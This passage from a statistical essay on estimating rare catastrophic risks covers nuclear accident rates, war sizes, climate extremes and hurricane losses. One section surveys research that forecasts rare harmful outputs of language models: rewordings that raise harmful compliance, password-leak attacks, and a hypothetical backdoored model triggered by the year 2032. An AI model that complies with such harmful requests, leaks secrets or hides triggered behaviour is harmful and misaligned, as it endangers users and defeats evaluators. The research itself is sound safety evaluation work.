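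The result is only as reliable as the models, and about 30 percent of non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010 followed routes that the NRC's models had left out. Actual accidents provide a rough check. Wheatley and colleagues consider one core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years to be the lower end of the plausible range for modern US plants. At that rate, the world's 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.15 accidents on average. There have been three, even if Fukushima's three damaged cores count as one accident, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 2,000. At one per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would have been 19 percent. The lower rate could still be right for today's best plants, since safety has improved, but it can't have been the historical average.

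Summing the probabilities also tends to overestimate the rate. Suppose an accident requires a power cut while a generator is out of action. If power cuts happen once every ten years and the generator is out of action 1 percent of the time, the true rate is one accident in 1,000 years. But the analyst adds the chance of a failed generator for every power cut and the chance of a power cut for every generator failure, so the total is at least double the true rate. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a Los Alamos study, compared four ways of estimating the rate from 1990–1993 data, but only with each other, because nobody knows the true rate.

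A few near misses can account for most of the total risk, even when many are recorded. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in ten years, of which two account for about 65 percent of the total risk. An estimate of that total from the 74 precursors is no more precise than one from about five equally serious events, so its relative standard error is at least 46 percent even if the probability assigned to each precursor is exactly right.

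The report finds no significant trend in the number of precursors (P = 0.6) and takes the absence of increases as a sign that the industry's risk management is effective. But with 37 precursors in each half of the decade, a test would reliably detect only a change in the rate by a factor of about 1.9 or more. The only significant trend among the nine tested was a decline at boiling-water reactors (P = 0.05). If the tests were independent, at least one would reach that level by chance about 37 percent of the time.

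### Does a near miss show fragility or working defences?

A near miss can be evidence of both. Suppose an accident requires a dangerous event followed by the failure of one last safeguard, and nobody knows how often that safeguard fails. Over T years there are k dangerous events, and the safeguard works every time. A large k makes the plant look fragile, but it also means that the safeguard has passed many tests. After k successes and no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on its chance of failing is about 3/k. Multiplying this by the rate of dangerous events gives an upper limit on the accident rate:

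(k/T) × (3/k) = 3/T

The number of near misses cancels out, so T years without an accident give the same limit whether or not anyone recorded the near misses.

Separate evidence of how often the safeguard fails changes this. If it failed in 20 of 1,000 routine tests, we would expect 0.2 accidents from ten dangerous events and two from a hundred. This is why precursor analysis works better for reactors than it would for wars. Pumps, valves and generators have long records of tests and failures, but nobody can run a thousand trials of a diplomatic crisis to measure how often a last-minute phone call fails to prevent war.

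Routine tests can still mislead, because an emergency may disable several safeguards at once. The operators of Fukushima Daini avoided an accident in 2011, which is evidence that a defence worked. But they had only one of their four external power lines left, so the margin was thin.

Near misses can also reveal a change earlier than accidents. If the frequency of dangerous events doubles and the safeguards stay equally reliable, the frequency of accidents will double too. But better reporting can also double the number of recorded near misses, and a workplace that punishes people for reporting mistakes may record very few near misses.

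### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle. Many companies concluded that preventing the small accidents at the base would prevent a similar share of the serious ones at the top.

Heinrich's ratio of minor to serious injuries is doubtful. The safety engineer Fred Manuele could not find Heinrich's original records, and a larger study by Frank Bird in 1969 found about 10 minor injuries for each serious one, rather than Heinrich's 29. Even a correct ratio would not show that minor and serious accidents share a cause.

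Suppose a plant has 10,000 slips and falls, one of them fatal, and 100 releases of high-pressure gas, ten of them fatal. Halving the slips and falls would roughly halve the number of accidents but reduce deaths by only about 5 percent. Doubling the gas releases would raise the number of accidents by 1 percent, too little to notice, but would nearly double deaths.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

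The triangle is easier to defend for accidents of a single type, and Heinrich described his 330 accidents as similar. Falls from ladders may well have a fairly stable ratio of minor to serious injuries, and preventing falls would then prevent both. Estimating that ratio to within a factor of two takes data on about eight major injuries, or some 2,600 accidents at Heinrich's ratio.

### Forecasting the rare outputs of language models

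Developers of language models, AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt, have a similar problem. They may test a model on thousands or millions of prompts before release, but users then send billions. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred.

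Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that nearly always get a safe reply. Replies vary at random, so even these prompts have a small probability p of producing a harmful one. The method converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores have an exponential tail, as the log excesses of a power law do. It fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line to rarer prompts.

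They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were much closer than that, some must have missed by a factor of thousands, although many of the probabilities involved were tiny. Forecasts from a lognormal curve fitted to all the scores were worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and were too low 72 percent of the time.

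Ten points are very few for such a long extrapolation. Suppose the straight line is exactly right, and we want the frequency of prompts 1,000 times rarer than the tenth-highest. The error formula still gives a 95 percent range that extends about a factor of 70 in each direction.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even when this assumption holds. Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into random noise, curvature in the tail, and the effect of rare kinds of prompt that the test set misses. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

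One remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method, by training it so that a line fitted to its scores on a small set of prompts also predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In one experiment, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts are especially effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. In a simple navigation game with rare layouts full of traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14.

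Training against a score can make it a worse measure of safety. The password score, for example, covers only the start of a reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

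### Making rare outputs common enough to measure

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare harmful replies mostly without extrapolation. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful replies, then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the version that produced it. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many replies for the same accuracy.

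Tests of 313 harmful requests show why such estimates are needed. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced only its most likely reply. With 10,000 random tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Wording also mattered. For one request to another model, a harmless-looking rephrasing raised the probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45.

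One test used a set of prompts to predict the highest risk in a second set, and the predictions matched well. But the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. Both sets came from randomly dividing 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so almost every request appeared in both. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new kinds of request.

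| Study | Prompts or tasks measured | Prompts or tasks predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, dangerous substances | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, password | 44 | 891 | Squared error 60 times smaller after training |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, navigation | 96 | 1,920 | Squared error 14 times smaller after training |
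| Angell and colleagues, reworded requests | About 2,300 | About 5,400 | Close match |

Researchers disagree about whether importance sampling or extrapolation works better. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) found importance sampling more accurate in small models. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri found extrapolation more accurate for full replies from a larger model. They blended the model with a less safe version, measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, and extended the trend back to the original model. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they warn that it may not be straight in other settings.

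None of these methods can detect a failure whose trigger is missing from the tests and from everything similar to them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. All its earlier outputs could be harmless, leaving no small failures to extrapolate from.

### The size of the harm

These studies estimate the probability of a bad output, not the harm that follows. A reply that begins with an offensive word and one that helps somebody make a chemical weapon can have the same probability. If users send N prompts, the expected number of harms larger than x is

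N × p × S(x)

where p is the average probability of a bad output and S(x) is the chance that a bad output causes harm larger than x. Suppose an analyst knows p to within a factor of two and estimates S(x) from 100 recorded harms, with an exponent of 1 and x at 1,000 times the threshold. The combined 95 percent range is a factor of about 4.6 each way. Knowing p perfectly would narrow it only to 3.9. Data on the harms themselves would help more, and AI incident databases, which a later section examines, are one place to look for them.

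Nuclear engineers make the same distinction by estimating core damage, radioactive releases and effects on the public in separate stages. Wheatley and colleagues consider the last stage the least developed. They multiply a cautious accident rate of one per 10,000 reactor-years by an average cost of $100 billion to get $10 million per reactor-year. The average cost is less reliable than the rate, because the exponents fitted to nuclear accident costs are mostly below 1, and with such exponents the sample average does not converge as more accidents are added.

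Safety training that halves p for every kind of bad output from a language model would halve the rate of harms of every size. But if the model becomes able to act through other software instead of only writing text, the same bad output could do far more damage, and the tail of harm could become heavier even though p had not changed.

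## How should beliefs about a tail change as events arrive?

Bayes' rule determines how far each new event should move an analyst's beliefs about a tail. For a power law, the calculation depends only on the number of events and the sum of their log excesses. On average, it takes about ten events to favour the new tail exponent over the old by 20 to 1 if the exponent has halved, and about 112 if it has fallen by a fifth. With fewer events, the conclusion depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand.

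### Updating the exponent and the rate

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each value of a before the new events. Multiplying it by the likelihood of those events at each value gives the posterior, the updated distribution. For n events whose log excesses add up to S, the likelihood is aⁿe^(−aS). A gamma distribution has the same shape, with a density proportional to a^(k−1)e^(−sa) and a mean of k/s, so a gamma prior produces a gamma posterior:

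gamma(k, s) becomes gamma(k + n, s + S)

Statisticians call such a prior conjugate. It works as if the analyst had already seen k events with log excesses adding up to s.

Beliefs about the event rate λ update in the same way. If the prior for λ is gamma(m, t), n events in T years change it to gamma(m + n, t + T). A prior based on Clauset's 51 large wars in 181 years has an average rate of 0.28 a year. Ten years without a large war would lower that to 0.27 but would not change beliefs about the exponent.

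The table shows how beliefs starting from two priors change over five invented events. Both priors have a mean of 0.5, but the weak one counts as much as two events (k = 2, s = 4) and the strong one as much as 50 (k = 50, s = 100), about as many as Clauset's list contains. The "giant" columns give the chance that the next event is more than 1,000 times the threshold.

| Event size, in multiples of the threshold | Weak prior: mean of a | Weak prior: giant next | Strong prior: mean of a | Strong prior: giant next |
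|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any event | 0.50 | 13% | 0.50 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 6.6% | 0.51 | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 3.3% | 0.51 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 2.7% | 0.52 | 3.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.4% | 0.53 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 0.58 | 4.1% | 0.51 | 3.3% |

Under the weak prior, four modest events nearly double the estimate of a, and one large event then reverses most of the increase. Under the strong prior, the estimate hardly changes. After all five events, the 95 percent range for a is 0.24 to 1.09 with the weak prior and 0.38 to 0.65 with the strong one.

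The same five events in any other order would give the same final row. The exponent a is constant in the model, so an old event counts as much as a recent one, and the estimate adjusts slowly to a real change. If the exponent jumped from 0.5 to 1, the mean would take about 100 new events to reach 0.75 under the strong prior and about four under the weak prior.

### Why uncertainty makes the tail heavier

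To forecast the next event, the analyst averages the power law over every value that a might have. With A = k + n and B = s + S, the result is

P(X > x) = [1 + ln(x/x_min)/B]^(−A)

This is the predictive tail. It falls as a power of the logarithm of x, so it eventually falls more slowly than any power law. Far out in the tail, the smallest plausible exponents account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. The chance that an event exceeds a million times the threshold is then about 0.8 percent, almost all of it from the case where a is 0.3. Using the average exponent of 0.6 would give 0.025 percent.

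In the example above, with the weak prior and five events, the chance of exceeding a million times the threshold is 0.46 percent, about 15 times the chance under a single power law with the mean exponent. With the strong prior, the ratio is only 1.5.

The predictive mean is infinite however many events the analyst sees, because a gamma distribution for the exponent always gives some probability to values below 1. After 1,000 events pointing to an exponent of 3, that probability would be less than 1 in 10^180, but the mean would still be infinite. This is a reason to distrust the mean as a guide to action.

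### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman applies the same mechanism to climate policy. He assumes that the logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, follows a normal distribution. This distribution has a thin tail, but its standard deviation is unknown. Averaging over that uncertainty, with n observations and a prior of strength k, produces a forecast that follows a Student t distribution. Its density exponent is n + k, so its tail exponent is n + k − 1. More data raise the exponent, but the tail remains a power law for any finite n.

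That tail describes the logarithm of consumption, so the chance that consumption itself falls to 1/x of today's level declines only as a power of ln x, as in the formula above. In the utility function Weitzman uses, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as a power of x, which grows much faster. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is then infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost anything today to secure it.

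Weitzman keeps the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite by setting a floor on consumption. He ties the floor to a parameter for what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. His "dismal theorem" states that, for any number of observations, the expected value grows without limit as this parameter grows. If the parameter is 100 times present consumption, the floor is 1 percent of today's level, and an extra unit there is worth 10,000 times as much as it is now. If the parameter is 1,000 times present consumption, the floor is 0.1 percent and the unit is worth a million times as much. With enough data, the expected value for any given floor converges to its true value, but no single amount of data is enough for every possible floor.

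Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, including that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that this assumption makes little sense, and that the infinity disappears if the value is capped. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of a $10 trillion plan to deflect an asteroid, which would be worthwhile under Weitzman's utility function even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

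Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that the infinity is easy to remove. A floor on consumption, a cut-off in the distribution or a prior that falls fast enough will remove it. But the finite answer then depends on the details of the device the analyst chose, and the data provide little information about those details.

Nordhaus also tried to measure the tail, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In a simple model where consumption losses follow a power law, the expected value of extra consumption is infinite only if the coefficient of risk aversion is at least as large as the tail exponent. (Nordhaus puts the limit one higher because his formula uses the exponent of the density, but he estimates the tail exponent.) Most of his estimates are between 3.7 and 4.5, well above the coefficient of 2 that Weitzman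 uses. But for falls of more than 70 percent, the estimate is 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A collapsing country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid, which might not be possible in a worldwide catastrophe.

The critics are right that an infinite expected value is no basis for policy. Weitzman's point that the answer depends on a part of the distribution with very little data holds up better. About 35 percent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere is still there a century later, so he also doubts that waiting to learn more is safe, which makes the speed of learning important.

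### How much evidence one event provides

Suppose an analyst wants to compare an old exponent, a₀, with a specific new one, a₁. An event with log excess Y multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the new exponent by (a₁/a₀)e^(−(a₁ − a₀)Y). If the new exponent is correct, Y averages 1/a₁, so the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows on average by

I = ln(a₁/a₀) + a₀/a₁ − 1

per event. Dividing ln 20, or about 3.0, by I gives the number of events at which the average evidence reaches a Bayes factor of 20.

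| Change in exponent | Evidence per event, I | Events for a Bayes factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 0.027 | 112 |
| Falls by a third | 0.095 | 32 |
| Halves | 0.307 | 10 |
| Rises by a quarter | 0.023 | 130 |
| Rises by half | 0.072 | 42 |
| Doubles | 0.193 | 16 |

A change to a heavier tail is quicker to detect than a change to a lighter one, because one large event can be strong evidence for it. If the old exponent was 1, a single event 1,600 times the threshold favours a halved exponent by 20 to 1. A single event can favour a doubled exponent by at most 2 to 1, and only if it barely crosses the threshold, so reaching 20 to 1 takes at least five events. When the exponent is as low as it is for wars, even enormous events are weaker evidence of a heavier tail. A war the size of the Second World War favours a fall from 0.53 to half that value by about 4 to 1.

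The table gives averages, but short series vary widely around them. If the exponent has halved, ten events produce a Bayes factor of at least 20 only 47 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 23 events.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst named both exponents in advance. If the new one is unknown, the analyst has to average the likelihood over a prior for it, which gives weight to values that turn out to be wrong. If the old exponent is 0.5 and the average log excess of ten events gives an estimate of exactly 0.25, the Bayes factor is 21.5 for an analyst who had named 0.25, but only 6 with the weak prior from the earlier example. With that prior, reaching a Bayes factor of 20 would take about 15 such events.

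### Alarms and delays

Someone monitoring a tail as events arrive doesn't know when a change will come, if it comes at all. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple alarm in 1954. It keeps a running score, W, adds the log of the likelihood ratio after each event, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative:

W_new = max(0, W_old + ln(a₁/a₀) − (a₁ − a₀)Y)

The alarm sounds when the score W passes a chosen level. While the old exponent holds, W tends to drift back to zero. After a change, it climbs by I per event on average. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

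In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging alarms by their worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that Page's method is the best possible by that standard (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*). The table shows the delays of Page's method when both exponents are known.

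| Change in exponent | Delay with a false alarm every 100 events | Delay with a false alarm every 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 30 events | 88 events |
| Halves | 8 events | 15 events |
| Doubles | 13 events | 24 events |

For large wars, a false alarm every 100 events means one every 350 years. At that setting, the alarm would take about 29 years on average to detect a halved exponent and about 44 years to detect a doubled one.

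Lorden also proved that when false alarms are very rare, occurring once in γ events, no method can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ / I. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore eventually adds at least ln 10 / I events to the delay, which is 7.5 if the exponent halves and 86 if it falls by a fifth. The delays in the table are shorter than ln γ / I because this limit is accurate only when γ is extremely large.

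Page's alarm will eventually sound even if nothing changes. Tang and colleagues instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The delay in detecting a change then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, because the limit has to cover every earlier chance of a false alarm. They study changes in an average, which includes changes in the average log excess. They also show that if a fixed share of the data may be corrupt, changes below a certain size remain undetectable however long the monitoring lasts, which is a serious restriction for death tolls.

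Other methods do not require the analyst to specify a new exponent. Boniece, Horváth and Trapani (2025), in *Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics*, compare incoming data with a historical sample to detect any difference in distribution. Their simplest version pools all the data since monitoring began, so years of unchanged data can dilute the evidence of a late change. Another version also checks shorter, more recent stretches. Both need a historical sample in which nothing changed. The paper includes a test for this, but researchers disagree about whether the earlier record of wars is stable.

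### A prior chance of change

A Bayesian version of the alarm starts with a hazard, h, the chance that the exponent changes before any given event. The odds that it has already changed then follow a simple rule:

new odds = (old odds + h)/(1 − h) × likelihood ratio of the latest event

For the five invented events, the old exponent is 0.5 and the possible new one is 1. If h is 1 in 50, the probability that the tail has become lighter rises to 19 percent after the four modest events and drops to 3 percent after the large one. If h is 1 in 500, it rises to 2 percent and drops to 0.3 percent. For large wars, these hazards correspond to one change every 175 years or every 1,750 years, and the record is too short to show which is closer to the truth.

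The full method, Bayesian online change-point detection, estimates the new exponent instead of fixing it in advance. It keeps a separate gamma posterior for the exponent for each possible date of the latest change, based only on the events since that date. When a new event arrives, the method gives more weight to the dates whose posteriors predicted it best.

### Evidence that allows repeated checking

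An analyst who repeats an ordinary 5 percent test after every event will eventually get a false alarm. Bayes factors against a fully specified old exponent avoid this problem. If the old exponent is correct, the Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 after every event. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. The analyst can therefore check after each event and stop at any time without exceeding that error rate. If the exponent has halved, the Bayes factor takes 13 events on average to reach 20.

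The guarantee holds only if the analyst chose the starting date before seeing the data. When the date of the change is unknown, the analyst can average the Bayes factors for several possible dates. With 50 equally weighted dates, the Bayes factor for the true date gets a weight of only one fiftieth, which can add about 13 events to the number needed to detect a halved exponent. The guarantee also fails if the assumed value of the old exponent is wrong, and data on 51 wars determine that value only to within about 14 percent.

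### Bayesian estimates of the decline of war

Spagat and colleagues apply gamma updating to the rate of conventional wars in Project Mars. They centre the prior for the later rate on the 1800–1950 average of 1.34 wars a year and update it with the wars of 1951 to 2011. There is a 91 percent chance that a rate drawn at random from the posterior is lower than one drawn from the prior. The chance is 79 percent if they centre the prior on the rate for 1900 to 1950, about 1.04 a year.

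They interpret these figures as probabilities of decline, but the comparison understates the evidence. The spread of the prior represents uncertainty about the later rate before seeing the data, and it is much wider than the uncertainty about the earlier rate, which 203 wars determine to within about 7 percent. A more direct method is to give each period its own gamma posterior, with priors that add no events, and calculate the chance that the later rate is lower:

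| Wars | Number in 1800–1950 | Number in 1951–2011 | Chance of a decline from 1800–1950 | Chance of a decline from 1900–1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conventional wars | 203 | 49 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| Over 100,000 battle deaths | 10 | 4 | 54% | 89% |

Whether the largest wars became rarer after 1950 depends on the baseline. Seven of the ten earlier ones began between 1900 and 1950, so they became rarer compared with that half-century but not compared with the whole period since 1800. Spagat and colleagues find the same pattern with their own measure, which becomes ambiguous for the largest wars and sometimes gives weak evidence against a decline. None of these figures is adjusted for the choice of 1950 as the dividing line.

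*Decline of war or end of positive check?* uses a similar comparison for the share of wars above a given size. The prior comes from the wars before a possible break date, and the posterior combines those wars with the later ones. The "probability of decline" is the probability that a draw from the posterior is below a draw from the prior, averaged over several war sizes. For deaths per person after 1947, the study reports a probability of at least 0.66, a threshold the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for "likely" outcomes.

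This measure also understates the strength of a change, because it includes the earlier wars on both sides of the comparison. Suppose 35 of 350 earlier wars were above some size, and 10 of 200 later ones were. The study's method would give a probability of decline of about 0.82, while comparing the two periods directly gives about 0.98. So 0.66 is not the probability that the risk of dying in battle fell. The peak of 0.37 for raw death tolls is also not good evidence against a decline, because the average includes the lowest size cut-off, 1,000 deaths. The probability there is always zero, since every war in the data is at least that large.

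### How much of the answer comes from the prior?

In the gamma calculation, the estimated average log excess is a weighted average of the prior's value and the data's. The prior's weight is k/(k + n), where k is the number of events the prior is worth and n is the number of new events. With a prior worth 50 events and only five new ones, the prior gets 91 percent of the weight.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that Bayesian methods cannot create information that the data lack, and that they need a reliable prior, which is hard to find. But it says they can work for the exponent of a power law if the analyst has a clear idea of its plausible range. The exponents of other kinds of catastrophe might provide that range, but only if the kind being studied resembles them.

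Spagat and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst could "stack the deck" against a decline by choosing a strong enough prior. For wars of all sizes, even a prior that counted all 203 earlier wars as direct evidence about the later rate would raise the estimate only from 0.80 to 1.19 a year, still below the earlier rate of 1.34. For wars with more than 100,000 deaths, a prior worth ten events would outweigh the four that occurred.

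Bayes factors can be sensitive to the prior even when estimates are not. For the ten events that pointed to a fall from 0.5 to 0.25, the Bayes factor is 1.4 in favour of a change if the analyst considers every new exponent between 0 and 3 equally plausible. If the range extends to 30, it is 0.14, which favours no change by 7 to 1. The estimate of the new exponent is about 0.28 in both cases. The wider range adds only values that the data rule out, but these lower the average likelihood under a change. A very vague prior is therefore not neutral when testing whether a tail has changed.

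More data do not help if the prior excludes the truth. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) cites Berk's 1966 result that the posterior then settles on whichever permitted distribution is closest to the true one. Suppose the exponent was 0.5 for 500 events and 1 for the next 500, but the analyst's model allows only a constant exponent. The posterior will settle near 0.67, with a 95 percent range of about 0.63 to 0.71, which excludes both true values.

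If the model is right, the estimates of analysts with different priors will converge as events arrive, but this can take a long time. Suppose one analyst's prior for the exponent has a mean of 0.5 and another's has a mean of 1, and each prior has the weight of 50 events. If the true exponent is 0.5, their estimates will come within 10 percent of each other after about 225 events, which would take about 800 years for large wars. If each prior has the weight of only five events, it will take about 80 years.

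## How do climate scientists decide that a change in extremes has emerged?

Climate scientists say that a change has emerged when the trend is large compared with natural variability. In climate models, the change in extreme heat has already emerged across much of the world, but a change in US hurricane damage could take centuries to emerge. The risk can rise long before a change emerges, so researchers also estimate how much warming has changed the probability of a particular kind of event. They can do this with fairly short records because they pool data from many places and rely on the physics of a warming atmosphere, which works like a strong prior.

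### Signal and noise

Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, define the time of emergence as the first year in which the signal-to-noise ratio passes a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2. The signal is the local warming since 1986–2005, which they estimate by fitting local temperature to a smoothed curve of global temperature. The noise is the year-to-year standard deviation of temperature in simulations without human influence.

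In the median projection, many tropical regions pass a ratio of 2 before 2030, while many places outside the tropics do so only after 2060. The tropics pass it sooner, even though they warm less, because their temperatures vary much less.

This threshold compares the signal with the spread of single years, rather than testing whether the signal is statistically significant. The average of 20 independent years has a spread about 4.5 times smaller, so previous studies that measured noise in 20-year averages found earlier emergence dates. Hawkins and Sutton prefer single years because people and ecosystems have adapted to the range they normally experience.

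The dates of emergence are very uncertain. In the three regions examined closely, the dates from the 15 climate models differed by at least 30 years, and in some cases by 60. The models differ in how much warming they predict and in how much natural variability they simulate, the latter by a factor of three in some places.

### Why extremes emerge later than averages

A season's hottest day varies more from year to year than its average temperature, because the average smooths out about 90 days of weather and the hottest day reflects only one. The same warming therefore takes longer to stand out in extremes than in averages.

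King, Donat and colleagues (2015), in *The timing of anthropogenic emergence in simulated climate extremes*, measured the delay in 23 simulations from six climate models. They compared each 20-year window with 1860–1910, using a test that responds to any difference between two distributions. They counted a change as having emerged once a window and all later ones differed significantly from the baseline. Temperature extremes emerged slightly later than averages. Rainfall extremes emerged much later or, in many regions, not before 2100.

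King and colleagues define extremes as the hottest, coldest or wettest days of each season. They chose these over once-in-a-century events, which would have left too few data. They date emergence by the first year of the window, so establishing that a change emerged in 2000 takes data up to 2019.

Averaging over large areas reduces the noise, which makes changes easier to detect, especially changes in extremes. For the world as a whole, temperature extremes had emerged before 2014 in every simulation. Extreme rainfall emerged around 2000 in the median simulation, but average rainfall had not yet emerged in most simulations. Average rainfall usually emerges first, but extreme rainfall emerges earlier at the global scale because it increases over more of the world's land than average rainfall does.

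### Hurricane losses

Losses are noisier still, because most wind damage in the United States comes from the few hurricanes that are intense when they reach land, and the cost depends on what they hit. In 2011, Ryan Crompton, Roger Pielke and John McAneney estimated how long a climate signal would take to emerge in these losses. *Signals of Anthropogenic Climate Change in Disaster Data* (Pielke, 2011) reprints their conclusions.

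One study simulated many possible future records of US hurricane losses to see how long a climate signal would take to emerge. It combined 106 years of losses, adjusted for inflation, population and wealth, with a 2010 projection by Morris Bender and colleagues, in which Atlantic hurricanes become rarer overall but those in the two strongest categories become 81 percent more frequent by 2100. With the projection from an ensemble of 18 climate models, the signal emerged after 260 years, by which time average losses had risen by 106 percent. With projections from individual models, it took between 120 and 550 years.

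That range includes both increases and decreases in damage. According to Pielke, two of the four individual models projected a decrease, and the longest wait is for a model in which damage falls by 9 percent.

Emanuel (2011), in *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage*, objected that Crompton and his co-authors had assumed that storms reaching land would change in the same proportion as all Atlantic storms. They had also sorted storms into only five categories, which misses any strengthening within the top one. Emanuel instead simulated 5,000 storms reaching the US coast for each of four climate models, in the climates of 1981–2000 and 2081–2100. He ran these storms over a map of insured property and built 1,000 histories of annual damage for each model, with the climate shifting steadily from the earlier state to the later one.

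Damage rose in three models, and the increase emerged after 40, 113 and 170 years. In the fourth, damage fell slightly, and the change did not emerge within 200 years. Changing the assumed relation between wind speed and damage had almost no effect on these times.

Both studies count a rising trend as having emerged when fewer than 5 percent of the simulated histories have a downward fitted slope. If average damage rises by β a year and annual damage has a standard deviation of σ, with normally distributed noise, that happens after about

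T = (5.7 σ/β)^(2/3)

years. Doubling the noise or halving the trend lengthens the wait by 59 percent. Bender's team expected the increase in the strongest storms to take at least 60 years to emerge in storm counts. The 260 years for losses imply that losses are up to nine times as noisy as storm counts, relative to their trends.

At the emergence date, a one-sided 5 percent test has only about an even chance of detecting the trend, as with Clauset's forecast for the post-war peace. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 32 percent longer.

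| Projection | Published emergence time | Years for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Emanuel, fastest model | 40 | 53 |
| Emanuel, second model | 113 | 150 |
| Emanuel, third model | 170 | 220 |
| Crompton and co-authors, fastest model | 120 | 160 |
| Crompton and co-authors, 18-model ensemble | 260 | 340 |
| Crompton and co-authors, slowest model (damage falls) | 550 | 720 |

Pielke regards Emanuel's results as confirmation, since only one of the four models gives an emergence time under a century. The two studies agree that losses are poorly suited to detecting a climate signal. Tom Knutson, who worked on the 2010 projection, similarly said that climate change should appear in the storms before it appears in the damage.

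A 2015 paper in *Nature Geoscience* did find a rise in US hurricane losses between 1900 and 2005 that common socioeconomic measures could not explain, according to a summary by Climate Signals. The paper attributed 2 to 12 percent of the losses in 2005 to climate change. With noise as large as Crompton's results imply, a simple trend test on a century of annual losses would detect a trend only if average losses more than doubled. The finding therefore depends heavily on the paper's models of growth in wealth and the distribution of losses.

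### Risk can change before anyone detects it

In Emanuel's fastest model, the trend in damage took 40 years to emerge, but the distribution of accumulated damage was clearly different from that of an unchanged climate after 25 years. Part of the gap arises because a trend test has to estimate the starting level of damage from the same short record, whereas in a simulation the old climate is known exactly. With that known baseline, a steady rise in damage, and normally distributed noise, accumulated damage gives equally strong evidence in about 70 percent as many years, or 28 instead of 40.

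The rest of the gap exists because a significance test demands strong evidence, while a change in risk matters whatever the evidence. Suppose temperatures at some place follow a normal distribution, and a very hot year used to have a 1 percent chance. The chance rises as the average warms:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of a year that hot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9% |
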